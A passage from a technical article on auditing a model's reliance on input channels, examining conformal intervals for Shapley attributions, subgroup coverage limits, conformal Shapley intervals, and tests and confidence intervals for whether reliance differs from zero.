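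An auditor who wants more assurance about their particular calibration set can use more extreme ranks. With 199 inputs, the 6th and 194th values give an average coverage of 94%, and coverage is at least 90% for about 98% of calibration sets. The 98% figure requires independent patients. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that exchangeability alone guarantees the average coverage, but not how close the coverage for individual calibration sets is to that average.

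### The guarantee holds for any score

The proof works for any fixed function that turns each record into a number, not just the Shapley formula. For example, if the function counted the letters in a patient's surname, the interval would still contain the new patient's count with probability at least 90%.

The guarantee therefore holds despite all the problems that made attributions hard to interpret in the previous section. The table shows the procedure's results for the hospital example with a large calibration set.

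| Channel and removal method | 90% interval | Coverage | Does f rely on the channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab value, marginal | −3.29 to 3.29 | 90% | Yes |
| Site tag, marginal | −1.645 to 1.645 | 90% | Yes |
| Note, marginal | 0 to 0 | 100% | No |
| Lab value, conditional | −2.37 to 2.37 | 90% | Yes |
| Note, conditional | −1.32 to 1.32 | 90% | No |
| Lab value, refitting when the target is B + noise | 0 to 0 | 100% | Yes |

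The correlation of 0.8 between the lab value and the note changes the attributions and therefore the intervals. It doesn't affect coverage, which requires only that the rows be exchangeable.

Learned shortcuts don't affect coverage either. The model is a fixed function by the time of the audit, and its attributions can be ranked like any other numbers. A model that used only the patient's clinic and not the lab value would also get valid intervals.

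But this means that correct coverage is not evidence that the score measures reliance. If the auditor checks the intervals on another 1,000 patients and finds that 90% of the attributions fall inside, that is the expected result for any fixed score without ties, even a meaningless one. The check can reveal a mistake in the ranks or a difference between the two groups of patients, but not a bug that swapped the labels of the lab value and the note throughout. With that bug, the program would report ±3.29 for a note that the model never uses, and the coverage would still be correct.

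Sampling error doesn't break the guarantee either. Watson and colleagues list three sources of error in their attributions: fitting the model to limited data, sampling replacement values and sampling subsets of channels. The interval covers the number the program computes, errors included, as long as the program treats every input the same way. But the errors affect what that number means. For example, if the program draws one new replacement record for each subset, even the unread note gets non-zero attributions, because the other channels' values change between runs.

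The interval is more like the reference range printed next to a blood test result, which shows where most people's values fall, than an ordinary conformal prediction. A hospital predicts a range for a patient's length of stay because the length is still unknown, whereas the auditor can compute a new patient's attribution by running the model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* lists the tolerance regions that Wilks studied in 1941 among the method's forerunners; these are ranges meant to contain a stated share of a population. An attribution outside the interval can flag an unusual patient, and Watson and colleagues suggest using the intervals to detect outliers.

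### Dependence between rows

Coverage can fail if the records depend on one another. Suppose the 200 calibration records come from only ten patients, with 20 nearly identical records each. The 10th smallest attribution then belongs to the patient with the lowest value and the 191st to the patient with the highest, so the interval effectively runs from the smallest to the largest of ten values. It contains an eleventh patient's attribution with probability 9/11, or 82%. With four patients and 50 records each, the probability would be 3/5, or 60%.

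*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) discusses the loss of exchangeability in databases with several observations of each patient. One remedy is to keep one randomly chosen record per patient, which makes the rows exchangeable again but discards most of the data. For analysts who want a coverage guarantee, the paper recommends repeating the subsampling and combining the results.

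Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep all the records and assume hierarchical exchangeability, which means that reordering the patients, or the records within a patient, leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. Every patient gets the same total weight, split equally among their records. With either remedy, the minimum of 19 for a two-sided 90% interval now applies to patients, so ten patients are too few.

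*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a new group that already has a few observations, such as a clinic that has just joined the hospital's network. The guarantee assumes that a group's size is unrelated to what its observations look like. That seems doubtful if the groups are individual patients, because sicker patients have more tests.

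Records collected over time can also depend on their neighbours. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, simulated a series in which each error is the sum of the current and previous t random shocks, so nearby errors are similar. The intervals reached their 90% target only when t was 0. The shortfall looked roughly proportional to t divided by the number of calibration points, and they proved a bound of this kind for a broad class of time series. So if the dependence fades within a few days, an audit with months of data should lose little coverage. A lasting change after deployment would still need fresh calibration data.

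Reusing the calibration inputs as background data creates a less obvious problem. Each calibration patient then helps determine their own attribution, but the new patient has no such influence on theirs. This happens to be harmless with marginal removal and f = 2A + B, because the background average shifts every patient's attribution for a channel by the same amount, including the new patient's, so the ranks stay the same.

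With conditional removal, using the same records for background and calibration can make the intervals much too narrow. Suppose the program fills absent channels from the background record that best matches the channels still present. A calibration patient's best match is their own record, so the program recovers the full output as soon as any channel is present, and each of the three channels gets a third of the credit. For a new patient, the program has to use someone else's record. The lab value's interval shrinks to about ±1.23 and contains the attributions of only about 55% of new patients. Using separate records for background and calibration avoids this.

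The safest way to get exchangeable rows is to draw them at random from a fixed list, such as all of last year's admissions. The guarantee then holds for another random record from that list, even if patients appear more than once or conditions changed during the year. Extending it to next month's patients also requires assuming that they resemble last year's. The auditor should draw the sample rather than the audited party, because whoever chooses the records can influence the width of the intervals.

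### Zero inside the interval

It is tempting to conclude that a model ignores a channel if its interval contains zero. An experiment by Watson and colleagues shows why this is wrong. They modified the Friedman benchmark, an artificial dataset for testing regression methods. Each record has ten independent inputs, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average outcome is

$$10\sin(\pi X_6X_7)+20(X_8-0.5)^2+10X_9+5X_{10}.$$

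The inputs X₁ to X₅ affect only how widely outcomes scatter around this average. Watson and colleagues trained a mean model of 100 decision trees on 2,000 records to predict the outcome, and a variance model to predict the size of the mean model's errors. The mean model should therefore use X₆ to X₁₀, and the variance model should use X₁ to X₅. The table gives the 90% intervals, averaged over 50 repetitions.

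| Input | Mean model: interval | Coverage | Variance model: interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | −0.150 to 0.070 | 89.8% | −0.512 to 0.541 | 90.0% |
| X₂ | −0.138 to 0.127 | 89.7% | −0.409 to 0.588 | 90.0% |
| X₃ | −0.070 to 0.091 | 90.4% | −0.227 to 0.302 | 90.0% |
| X₄ | −0.094 to 0.096 | 90.0% | −0.477 to 1.025 | 89.8% |
| X₅ | −0.149 to 0.093 | 90.4% | −0.266 to 0.324 | 90.1% |
| X₆ | −4.310 to 2.203 | 89.5% | −0.041 to 0.057 | 90.4% |
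| X₇ | −4.496 to 2.268 | 89.7% | −0.047 to 0.103 | 90.2% |
| X₈ | −1.279 to 2.293 | 89.8% | −0.047 to 0.051 | 89.7% |
| X₉ | −4.588 to 4.134 | 90.0% | −0.052 to 0.129 | 90.0% |
| X₁₀ | −1.886 to 1.927 | 89.8% | −0.051 to 0.065 | 90.2% |

Coverage is close to 90% for every input in both models, whether or not the input matters. All 20 intervals contain zero, so an auditor who cleared every input with zero in its interval would clear all ten in both models. That would include X₉, which has one of the strongest effects on the average outcome and whose interval in the mean model runs from −4.588 to 4.134. X₃ has no effect on the average, and its interval runs from −0.070 to 0.091.

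The formula explains the interval for X₉. This input adds 10x to the average outcome. When it is absent, its replacements add 10 × 0.5 = 5 on average. Its attribution is therefore roughly

$$\varphi_9\approx 10x-5=10(x-0.5),$$

which is positive for half the records and negative for the other half. The middle 90% of x values run from 0.05 to 0.95, so the interval should be about −4.5 to 4.5, close to what the experiment found.

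This also happens outside the benchmark. An attribution measures how a channel's actual content changes the output compared with typical content, and the difference is small for typical records. If the background data come from the same population as the patients, attributions under conditional removal average exactly zero for every channel of every model. The same holds under marginal removal if the channels are independent or the model adds up their effects, as f = 2A + B does. An interval around the middle of the distribution of attributions will therefore usually contain zero.

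Watson and colleagues also call the range a "confidence interval", which makes the misreading easy. A confidence interval for a fixed number, such as the average squared attribution, shrinks as the auditor adds data. But the conformal interval approaches the 5th and 95th percentiles of the attributions, so the lab value's interval stays near ±3.29 however many patients are added.

They note that one can also turn the interval into a p-value, but the null hypothesis would be that a new attribution of zero is exchangeable with the calibration attributions. For the lab value, zero is as typical as an attribution can be, so the p-value would be close to 1 for the channel the model relies on most. Testing whether reliance itself is zero requires a different null hypothesis.

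### Reading the width

The useful information is in the interval's width. In the mean model, the interval for X₉ is about 54 times as wide as the one for X₃. The narrowest interval among the five inputs that affect the mean is 13 times as wide as the widest among the other five. In the variance model, the corresponding ratio is about 3. Watson and colleagues point out that whether an interval is small or large depends on the context. In the hospital, the auditor could compare the width with the change in risk score that would lead a doctor to treat a patient differently.

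The intervals for X₁ to X₅ in the mean model are narrow, but they aren't [0, 0] like the note's, probably because the fitted trees picked up chance patterns in the 2,000 training records. If so, the model relies on these inputs a little, even though the true average doesn't depend on them.

A narrow interval can also hide strong reliance that affects only a few patients. Suppose a model adds 5 to the risk score of everyone from one small clinic, which treats 2% of the patients. The site tag's marginal attribution is 4.9 for these patients and −0.1 for everyone else. Among 199 calibration patients, about four come from the clinic, and their attributions take the highest ranks, well above the 190th. The interval is therefore [−0.1, −0.1], which has zero width even though the model uses the kind of shortcut the auditor is looking for. Listing the largest and smallest attributions next to the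 interval would reveal the shortcut. So would the average squared attribution, which is about 0.49 rather than the 0.01 it would be if every patient's attribution were −0.1.

Watson and colleagues describe narrow intervals around zero as "necessary (but not sufficient)" evidence that a feature is uninformative. The small clinic shows why they aren't sufficient. They are necessary for claiming that the model ignores a channel if the auditor uses marginal removal, but not if the auditor uses conditional removal. Under marginal removal, an unread channel always gets [0, 0], apart from sampling error, while under conditional removal the unread note gets ±1.32.

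### Intervals for other kinds of uncertainty

Other researchers have combined Shapley values with intervals for different purposes. *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction* (Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson, 2024) deals with approximation error. When a model has too many features for exact Shapley values, analysts can use faster methods such as FastSHAP, which trains a model to estimate them. Alkhatib and colleagues measure how similar the estimates are to the exact values and use conformal prediction to bound the similarity for a new input. The bounds apply to the whole set of attributions, whereas an earlier method treated each feature separately.

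Alkhatib and colleagues tested the approach on 20 public datasets and found that the bounds were often tight enough to help a user decide whether to trust an approximation. Coverage is informative about the quality of the approximation here because it can be compared with an exact value. But that exact value still depends on the value function. A method that perfectly approximated the note's conditional attribution of 0.8C would get tight bounds even though the model doesn't use the note. An auditor with only three channels can compute every subset, so they don't need the bounds.

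*But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) addresses uncertainty about the model itself. Two models can predict almost equally well and have very different attributions, so the attributions of one fitted model may be a poor guide to the process that generated the data. One of the paper's methods collects all the models whose error is close enough to the lowest found and reports the range of their attributions. In a simulated example, the outcome depended on only one of three features, but a second was highly correlated with that one. Linear models fitted to 100 subsamples consistently underestimated the importance of the feature that mattered, while the paper's wider intervals included the true value.

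They design their intervals for scientific inquiry, which they distinguish from model auditing. A researcher who wants to know whether the lab value really predicts pneumonia should care that another good model might have used the note instead. The hospital's auditor only has to examine the installed model.

Rather than computing a conformal interval for a Shapley value, *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide a conformal prediction interval among the features, which helps explain why a prediction is uncertain.

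Watson and colleagues' interval has the same endpoints for every patient, whether from the small clinic or a large one. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) instead uses endpoints that vary with the input.

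## Intervals that adapt to each input

In the small-clinic example, the site tag's interval of [−0.1, −0.1] contains the attributions of 98% of all patients, but none from the clinic where the model uses the shortcut. It still satisfies the 90% guarantee, which applies only to average coverage across patients. Letting the endpoints vary with the input could help, but any such method can provide only limited guarantees.

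### How an average hides a subgroup

In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), Vovk measured the problem on a spam filter whose prediction sets were supposed to miss the right label 5% of the time. Over eight runs they missed it 5.75% of the time, but the rate was 9.06% for spam and 3.64% for legitimate email. Calibrating the two classes separately brought the rates to 5.15% and 5.10%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports the same pattern for images of skin lesions, where coverage met its target overall and exceeded it for ordinary moles but fell short for every other class, including melanoma.

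Average coverage puts some limit on how bad this can get. Colombo (2026) proves in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* that for any δ between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With a 90% target and δ = 0.2, at least 80% of inputs have coverage of 50% or more. At δ = 0.1 the bound drops to zero, so it allows one patient in ten to have an interval that never contains the right value.

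Colombo also gives a sharper bound that uses the variance of coverage across inputs, and suggests reporting this variance. The proposed estimate averages hits and misses over a few similar inputs, so it is noisy. It uses five neighbours for a dataset of 1,994 communities. With five neighbours and a 95% target, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.0095, and the reported values are 0.007 to 0.010. An auditor would need larger neighbourhoods to learn much from the reported variance.

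Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, tested two standard methods on forecasts of Alzheimer's biomarkers in two patient cohorts. One method used a single band for all patients, and the other used a separate band for each subgroup. In 57 of 68 combinations of high-risk subgroup, forecasting model and coverage target, at least one method's coverage was more than a percentage point below the target. For the patients with the most severe symptoms in one cohort, the single band had 82.5% coverage against a target of 90%.

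Separate bands can lower coverage. For people with two copies of the APOE4 risk gene, coverage was 86.7% with the common band and 55.6% with a separate band. The subgroup had too few calibration patients. A one-sided band that ends at the largest of n calibration errors has coverage of n/(n + 1), or 83% with five patients.

### Why exact coverage for every input is impossible

Ideally, the interval would have 90% coverage for every possible input x. Vovk proved that this is out of reach without assumptions about the data, in a version of an earlier result by Lei and Wasserman. Suppose a method guarantees

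$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y_{\text{new}}\in\hat C(X_{\text{new}})\mid X_{\text{new}}=x\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

for every distribution of the data and almost every x. Then, for every distribution, the interval at almost every x that has probability zero is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. This includes nearly any input with a continuous measurement in it.

The proof assumes that the method sometimes gives a finite interval on some region of inputs, and shrinks that region until the calibration set almost certainly contains no points from it. It then changes the data only inside this region, so that outcomes there spread over an enormous range. The calibration set looks the same as before, so the method still gives the same finite interval, which now misses nearly every outcome in the region. To cover the outcomes after any such change, the method has to give infinite intervals.

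The theorem does not apply to inputs that recur. If the input is just a clinic code, the auditor can calibrate on that clinic's patients alone, given enough of them.

A weaker requirement is 90% coverage (α = 0.1) in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) show in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that an ordinary interval with average coverage 1 − αδ meets this requirement, and that no method can achieve a substantially shorter expected length. To cover every subgroup at least as large as the 2% clinic, the hospital would need 99.8% intervals, which would widen the lab value's interval from ±3.29 to about ±6.18.

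The impossibility theorem is about quantities that the input doesn't determine, such as a future outcome. With a fixed model and removal method, the whole record determines the attribution, so the auditor can report a single point with 100% coverage. The theorem applies to an audit when the interval can use only a few facts from the record, such as age and sex, or when the attribution itself depends on an outcome nobody has observed yet.

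### Choosing where coverage should hold

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from a different way of writing the impossible goal. Coverage is exact at every input if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(X)\,\bigl(\mathbf 1\{\text{covered}\}-(1-\alpha)\bigr)\bigr]=0$$

for every function w that assigns weights to inputs. If w is 1 for everyone, this is average coverage. If w is 1 for the small clinic's patients and 0 for everyone else, it is coverage in that clinic. The auditor can choose a manageable class of weightings and ask for coverage under those.

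The method replaces the single cut-off with a curve fitted by quantile regression. For a curve at the 95th percentile, the regression penalizes a point above the curve 19 times as much per unit of distance as a point below it. The fit includes the new input, with a trial value for its unknown score, so that the new input is treated like the calibration inputs. For a finite list of groups, which may overlap, the intervals have at least the target coverage in every group.

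The class can also include a kernel part, which lets the curve bend so that similar inputs get similar endpoints. Such a curve could pass through every data point and give useless intervals, so the fit penalises its complexity with a weight λ. The penalty reduces coverage somewhat, but Gibbs and colleagues show that the reduction can be estimated from the fitted curve, and that coverage is essentially unaffected for weightings outside the penalised part.

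A test of this method on crime rates in American communities left the terms for racial make-up unpenalised. Over 200 random splits of the data, coverage reached 90% under each racial weighting, whereas ordinary conformal intervals reached 90% only on average. The fitted curve also predicted that coverage would be too low for communities with older populations.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) lists the practical drawbacks: the user must specify the class of weightings in advance, every new input needs its own threshold, and the prediction sets were much larger than necessary. *SpeedCP* (2025) reports that the kernel version is often too slow for large datasets and offers a faster one.

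### Conformal Shapley intervals

Chandy and colleagues apply this method to Shapley values in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split the data, and use one part to train a separate model f_S for every subset S of channels.
2. For each calibration record, value a subset by how much it reduces the prediction loss ℓ, compared with a prediction that uses no channels: v(S) = ℓ(y, f_∅) − ℓ(y, f_S(x_S)).
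3. Compute each channel's Shapley value φ_j from these values.
4. Fit a lower and an upper quantile curve to the attributions, at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. The interval for a new input runs from one curve to the other.

To choose at most q channels for an input, they take those with the highest upper ends.

The second step uses the true outcome y, so a new patient's attribution cannot be computed until the outcome is known. The interval is therefore a prediction of that attribution rather than a reference range. An attribution can be negative, which means the channel made the model's prediction for that patient worse.

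In the hospital example, suppose the outcome is 2A + B plus noise and the loss is squared error. With plenty of data, the average attributions are 2.72 for the lab value, 1 for the site tag and 1.28 for the note. The note ranks above the site tag even though the deployed model takes the site tag as input and not the note.

Lemma 1 gives the coverage guarantee. Write a weighting as w(x) = w_K(x) + Ω(x)ᵀb, with a kernel part and a linear part in some chosen features Ω. Let û_K and l̂_K be the kernel parts of the fitted upper and lower curves, and β̂_u and β̂_l their linear coefficients. For a non-negative w with a positive average, and with the penalties that Chandy and colleagues use, the lemma becomes

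$$\mathbb{P}_w\bigl(\varphi_j\in\hat C_j\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\frac{2\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\langle \hat u_K-\hat l_K,\;w_K\rangle+2\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\beta_u-\hat\beta_l)^{\top}b\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}[w(X)]}.$$

If new inputs arrive in the proportions given by w, the interval contains the attribution with probability at least 1 − α, minus a shortfall from the two penalties.

The second penalty departs from the method of Gibbs and colleagues, who leave the linear part unpenalised. If Ω includes a constant term, penalising that term reduces even average coverage. For example, if the auditor fits only a constant for each end of the interval to the lab value's marginal attributions, 2A, with λ₂ = 0.01, the penalty pulls both ends towards zero. The interval shrinks from ±3.29 to about ±2.55, and coverage drops from 90% to about 80%. If the auditor recorded the same attributions in units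 ten times as large, coverage would be about 89%, so the result depends on the units. If Ω has no constant term, the lemma may not apply to average coverage.

The method also differs from its proof. The fitting problem that Chandy and colleagues print appears to use only the calibration half, while the proof also includes the new input. When Gibbs and colleagues simulated linear quantile regression without the new input, coverage fell noticeably short of the target once the number of terms reached 5 to 10% of the number of calibration records.

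### What the selection guarantee needs

Chandy and colleagues also claim that the selected channels predict nearly as well as the best set of the same size. This claim requires much stronger assumptions than coverage does.

| Result | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Coverage, minus the shortfall | Calibration and new inputs are exchangeable |
| Near-optimal selection for classification | Also bounded attributions and nearly independent channels |
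| Near-optimal selection for regression | Also bounded attributions, a linear relationship and normally distributed features |

Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee is weak because it subtracts a bound on the width of every interval involved. The kernel contributes 2κ√(B/λ₁) to that bound, where B limits the size of an attribution and κ is 1 for a Gaussian kernel. With B = 1 and λ₁ = 0.01, this is 20 per channel, although attributions can only range from −1 to 1. A larger λ₁ would tighten the bound but increase the coverage shortfall.

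Selection goes wrong in the hospital example, which is linear and normally distributed apart from the bound on attributions. An analyst who picks two channels by average attribution takes the lab value and the note, which together reduce the mean squared error by 4. The lab value and the site tag would have reduced it by 5. Ranking by the upper ends of fixed intervals gives the same choice when the outcome has little noise. The ranking doesn't account for the note being redundant once the lab value is included. The guarantee doesn't rule out this choice, since the site tag's interval alone is several units wide.

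### Three experiments without measured coverage

The first experiment used artificial data with ten correlated channels of three numbers each. Chandy and colleagues trained linear regressions on 250 records, calibrated on another 250 and tested on 500. Refitting the model for every subset of channels is easy with linear regression but would be hard with most other models. Predictions improved almost steadily as they allowed more channels, and came close to the full model's performance with far fewer than ten.

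For the second, they cut the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset into nine patches and trained a small neural network on each subset of patches for one pass over the data. The central patch had the highest average attribution. When the method could select only one patch per image, it chose the centre most often, and accuracy remained strong. But the quantile curves took a compressed version of the image as input, so the method used information from the other patches to choose one. The result therefore doesn't show that a system could do without them.

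The third experiment is closest to a hospital audit. It used data from 557 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative and three imaging channels: the disease-linked proteins amyloid-β and tau, and cortical thickness from MRI. The target was a score for memory and cognition. Chandy and colleagues split 350 people evenly between training and calibration and kept the rest for testing. The intervals depended on sex, education, APOE genotype, diagnosis and age, so the method could choose a scan before anyone took it. Prediction improved quickly up to two channels, then levelled off or got slightly worse.

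The results of all three experiments show how well the selected channels predict, but not how often the intervals contained the attributions, either overall or by subgroup. The lemma is about this coverage, and checking it would have been simple because the outcomes of the test records were available. Zhong and colleagues' results, partly from the same Alzheimer's data, are a reason not to assume that coverage holds within subgroups, although they concern predictions rather than attributions.

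### The table of p-values

Chandy and colleagues also tested whether each imaging channel matters in each of 12 subgroups of the Alzheimer's data. Of the 36 p-values, 11 are below 0.001, including two printed as 0, and 14 are 1.00. Only seven lie between 0.05 and 0.95. This pattern is strange for a test set of 207 people divided into subgroups.

The test itself can produce such a pattern. It is a one-sided t-test that treats values read off the fitted curve as independent measurements, but they all come from one curve, fitted to one calibration set of 175 people. If that set happened to push the curve up for women, it did so for all of them, and including more women in the test doesn't average out the error.

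Suppose the curve's values in a subgroup average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Evaluating the curve at 25 points gives a t-statistic of 1 and a p-value of about 0.16. Increasing that to 2,500 points raises the t-statistic to 10 and lowers the p-value to about 10⁻²³, although the extra points add no information about the channel. If the average were −0.02 instead, adding points would move the p-value toward 1.00.

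Chandy and colleagues mention no correction for running 36 tests. If no channel mattered and the tests were valid, about two would still give p-values below 0.05. But dividing the threshold by 36 would remove only 4 of the 15 results below 0.05, so a correction wouldn't fix the main problem.

In a one-sided test for a positive contribution, a p-value near 1 means that the estimate is clearly negative, not near zero. All three channels have a p-value of 1.00 for people with mild cognitive impairment, which Chandy and colleagues interpret as a weaker signal at this stage. But attributions add up to the total reduction in loss, so three negative averages would mean that the full model predicted these people's scores worse than a model with no imaging. Overfitting is a possible reason, since each model was trained on only 175 people.

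The medical explanations are also a weak check. For patients with Alzheimer's disease, the table lists amyloid-β and MRI as significant and tau at 1.00. Chandy and colleagues call this result consistent with evidence that tau and neurodegeneration are closely linked, but that evidence would fit at least as well if tau had been significant.

### Running the method on the deployed model

These intervals describe refitted models, but the auditor is asking about the one the hospital has installed. This mismatch would remain even with perfect coverage and sound p-values.

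The auditor could keep the quantile curves and redefine the value function v(S) as the deployed model's average output under marginal removal. This requires no training and no outcomes. The coverage argument still holds, and the attributions would again be 2A, B and 0.

In the small-clinic example, an interval that depends on the clinic would be [4.9, 4.9] for that clinic's patients and [−0.1, −0.1] for everyone else, which reveals the shortcut that the common interval hid. The auditor should leave the clinic terms unpenalised and measure coverage for each clinic on patients held out for this check. A random sample would need about 950 patients to include, on average, the minimum of 19 from the clinic, so sampling the clinic separately requires fewer patients.

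The auditor could also keep the loss-based value function but apply it to the deployed model, to learn whether a channel helps or harms the model's accuracy. Suppose the true outcome depends only on the site tag, while the model still computes 2A + B. Including the lab value then raises the squared error by 4 on average, so the lab value's average attribution is −4. A one-sided test for a positive contribution would give the lab value a p-value near 1.00, even though the model relies on it most.

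## Testing whether reliance differs from zero

A test of reliance needs a null hypothesis that is true only when the model ignores the channel. The obvious choice, taken from the definition of reliance, is that replacing the channel's content while holding everything else fixed never changes the output.

If the model is deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output, the auditor hardly needs statistics to reject the hypothesis that reliance is zero. For example, suppose a patient with A = 2 and B = 1 has a score of 5. If changing the site tag to 0 lowers the score to 4, that pair of inputs proves that the model relies on the site tag. A larger sample is needed only to measure how often and how strongly the output changes.

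Some models give slightly different outputs for the same input, for example because they sample their answers. For these models, the auditor should first run the unchanged input several times, then count only differences larger than those between these runs.

### Showing that a channel doesn't matter

It is much harder to show that a model ignores a channel. Suppose the auditor picks 300 patients at random, replaces each patient's note with one from another random patient, and sees no change in any score. The model might still use the note in some record the auditor didn't test.

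The 300 trials do limit how common such records can be. If the output changed for 1% of all possible pairs of patient and replacement, the chance of seeing no change in 300 random pairs would be

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.049.$$

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of pairs are affected. But if the output changes for one pair in a thousand, 74% of such audits will miss it, so finding cues that appear in few inputs requires a targeted search.

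Zero is also rarely the most useful threshold, because trained models tend to rely at least slightly on every feature. Gnasso tested gradient-boosted models of concrete strength and California house prices, with eight features each. All 16 features were significant, even after a correction for multiple tests. In the concrete model, the concrete's age had an importance of 108 and its ash content had an importance of 5, so a list of significant features that includes both is little help to an auditor.

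It is better to set a tolerance before looking at the results. For example, the auditor could decide to ignore changes in the score of up to 0.1, and to accept larger changes in up to 1% of pairs. There are then two null hypotheses to test:

- To show that reliance exceeds the tolerance, the auditor has to reject the hypothesis that at most 1% of pairs change by more than 0.1.
- To clear the channel, the auditor has to reject the hypothesis that at least 1% of pairs do.

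If the data reject neither hypothesis, the auditor needs more pairs. Clearing the channel at 95% confidence takes 299 pairs if no change exceeds the tolerance, 473 if one does, and 628 if two do. In the hospital example, replacing the site tag changes the score by more than 0.1 in 94% of pairs, and replacing the note never changes it.

### A number that is zero only for an unread channel

Counting changed pairs shows how many changes exceed the tolerance but ignores how large they are. Attributions include the size, but positive and negative contributions can cancel. Squaring each patient's attribution prevents cancellation between patients, but contributions can still cancel within one patient's attribution, as they did for XOR at the input (1, 1).

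The average squared attribution avoids both problems if the auditor draws the channels independently in both the inputs and the background data. The auditor can do this by building each record from a lab value, a site tag and a note that come from three different patients.

With independent channels, a standard decomposition called the functional ANOVA expansion (from "analysis of variance") splits any model's output into separate terms, provided the output has finite variance:

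$$f(X)=f_\varnothing+\sum_{T\neq\varnothing} f_T(X_T).$$

Here f_∅ is the average output, and each set T of channels has its own term. The term for the lab value alone is the average output at that lab value minus the overall average. The term for the lab value and the note together is what their combination adds beyond their separate effects, and so on for larger sets. Each term averages to zero over any one of its channels, so different terms are uncorrelated.

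Marginal removal averages over the absent channels. This leaves f_∅ and exactly those terms whose channels are all present. When channels arrive in random order, the term for T therefore appears when the last channel in T arrives. Each member of T is equally likely to be last, so they share the term equally:

$$\varphi_j(X)=\sum_{T\ni j}\frac{f_T(X_T)}{|T|}.$$

Because the terms are uncorrelated, their cross-products vanish when the auditor squares this and averages:

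$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\varphi_j^2\bigr]=\sum_{T\ni j}\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_T^2\bigr]}{|T|^2}.$$

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so the sum is zero only if every term involving channel j is zero. In that case, the other channels determine the output, except possibly on input combinations that have probability zero. Conversely, a channel the model doesn't read always has a marginal attribution of zero.

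For the hospital's model, the attributions are 2A, B and 0, so the average squared attributions are 4, 1 and 0. For XOR with two independent fair coins, neither coin has an effect on its own, but the pair's term is ½ or −½. Each coin's attribution is half of that, ¼ or −¼, so its average square is 1/16.

Independence is essential. Suppose two fields in the hospital's database are copies of each other, each equal to 1 or −1 equally often, and a model outputs their product. It gives 1 when the copies agree and −1 when they don't. Replacing either field with its opposite flips the output. But if the auditor uses real records, the copies always agree, so v(∅) = 1. With only one field present, the other is 1 or −1 at random and the average output is 0. The first field's attribution is

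$$\tfrac12(0-1)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0$$

for every patient, and so is the second's. If the auditor draws the two fields independently, the attributions become ½ or −½ and the average square is ¼.

Many of these records are implausible, so an auditor who finds reliance this way should check how much of it remains among realistic ones.

A 95% confidence interval for the average squared attribution is the sample average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 500 records, the hospital's auditor would typically get about 4 ± 0.50 for the lab value, about 1 ± 0.12 for the site tag, and exactly 0 for the note. Unlike a conformal interval, this one narrows as the auditor adds records. If the auditor tolerates a typical attribution of up to 0.1, they can check whether the interval lies above or below 0.1² = 0.01. The normal approximation becomes unreliable when a few records account for most of the total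 squared attribution.

Sampling error in the attributions inflates their squares. If the auditor averages over 20 fresh background records for each patient, the site tag's average square is about 1.05 instead of 1. The auditor can remove this bias by computing each attribution twice, with separate background records, and multiplying the two results, because independent errors average out in a product. Gnasso uses the same method for squared prediction losses.

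### Confidence intervals when the true relationship is the target

Shapley attributions of a model's predictions are usually called SHAP. Software for them often summarises a feature by its average absolute or average squared attribution. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct confidence intervals for both summaries under marginal removal.

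However, their attributions describe the true regression function, which is the expected outcome given all the inputs, rather than an installed model. If the outcome depended only on the site tag, the lab value's average squared attribution would be 0 for the true regression function, even though it is 4 for the hospital's model.

The analyst has to estimate the unknown true regression function, and errors in the estimate carry over to the attributions. Plugging in a fitted model would give a valid interval only if the model's error shrank faster than 1/√n with n records, which is generally impossible. Whitehouse and colleagues add correction terms that use the fitted model's errors on observed outcomes. These terms cancel the leading part of the bias, so the error in the estimated attributions only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), with similar conditions on the other estimates.

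The average absolute attribution needs an extra step because the absolute value has a corner at zero, and many patients may have attributions of zero. The method replaces |φ| with the smooth function |φ| tanh(β|φ|) and increases β with the sample size, so that the smooth function converges to |φ|.

The theory assumes that the channels are not too dependent. One condition limits the ratio between how likely a record would be if the channels were independent and how likely it actually is. For two normally distributed channels, this condition fails once their correlation reaches 0.5, so the theorem doesn't cover the hospital's data, where the lab value and the note have a correlation of 0.8.

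The estimate is also no longer approximately normal when the true value is exactly zero, the case that matters most for a test. If a feature is irrelevant, all its attributions are zero and the estimated standard error shrinks towards zero, so it is hard to prove that the interval covers the true value. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a floor under the estimated variance, which makes the interval wider than necessary for weak features but keeps it valid. They leave a full test of relevance to future work.

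Their experiment with five features measured how accurately the method learns individual attributions, but not how often the intervals cover the true average. With 500 training records, the mean squared error was 0.681, compared with 1.745 for a version without corrections that split the data between its two fitting steps. With 20,000 records, the errors were 0.141 and 0.288.

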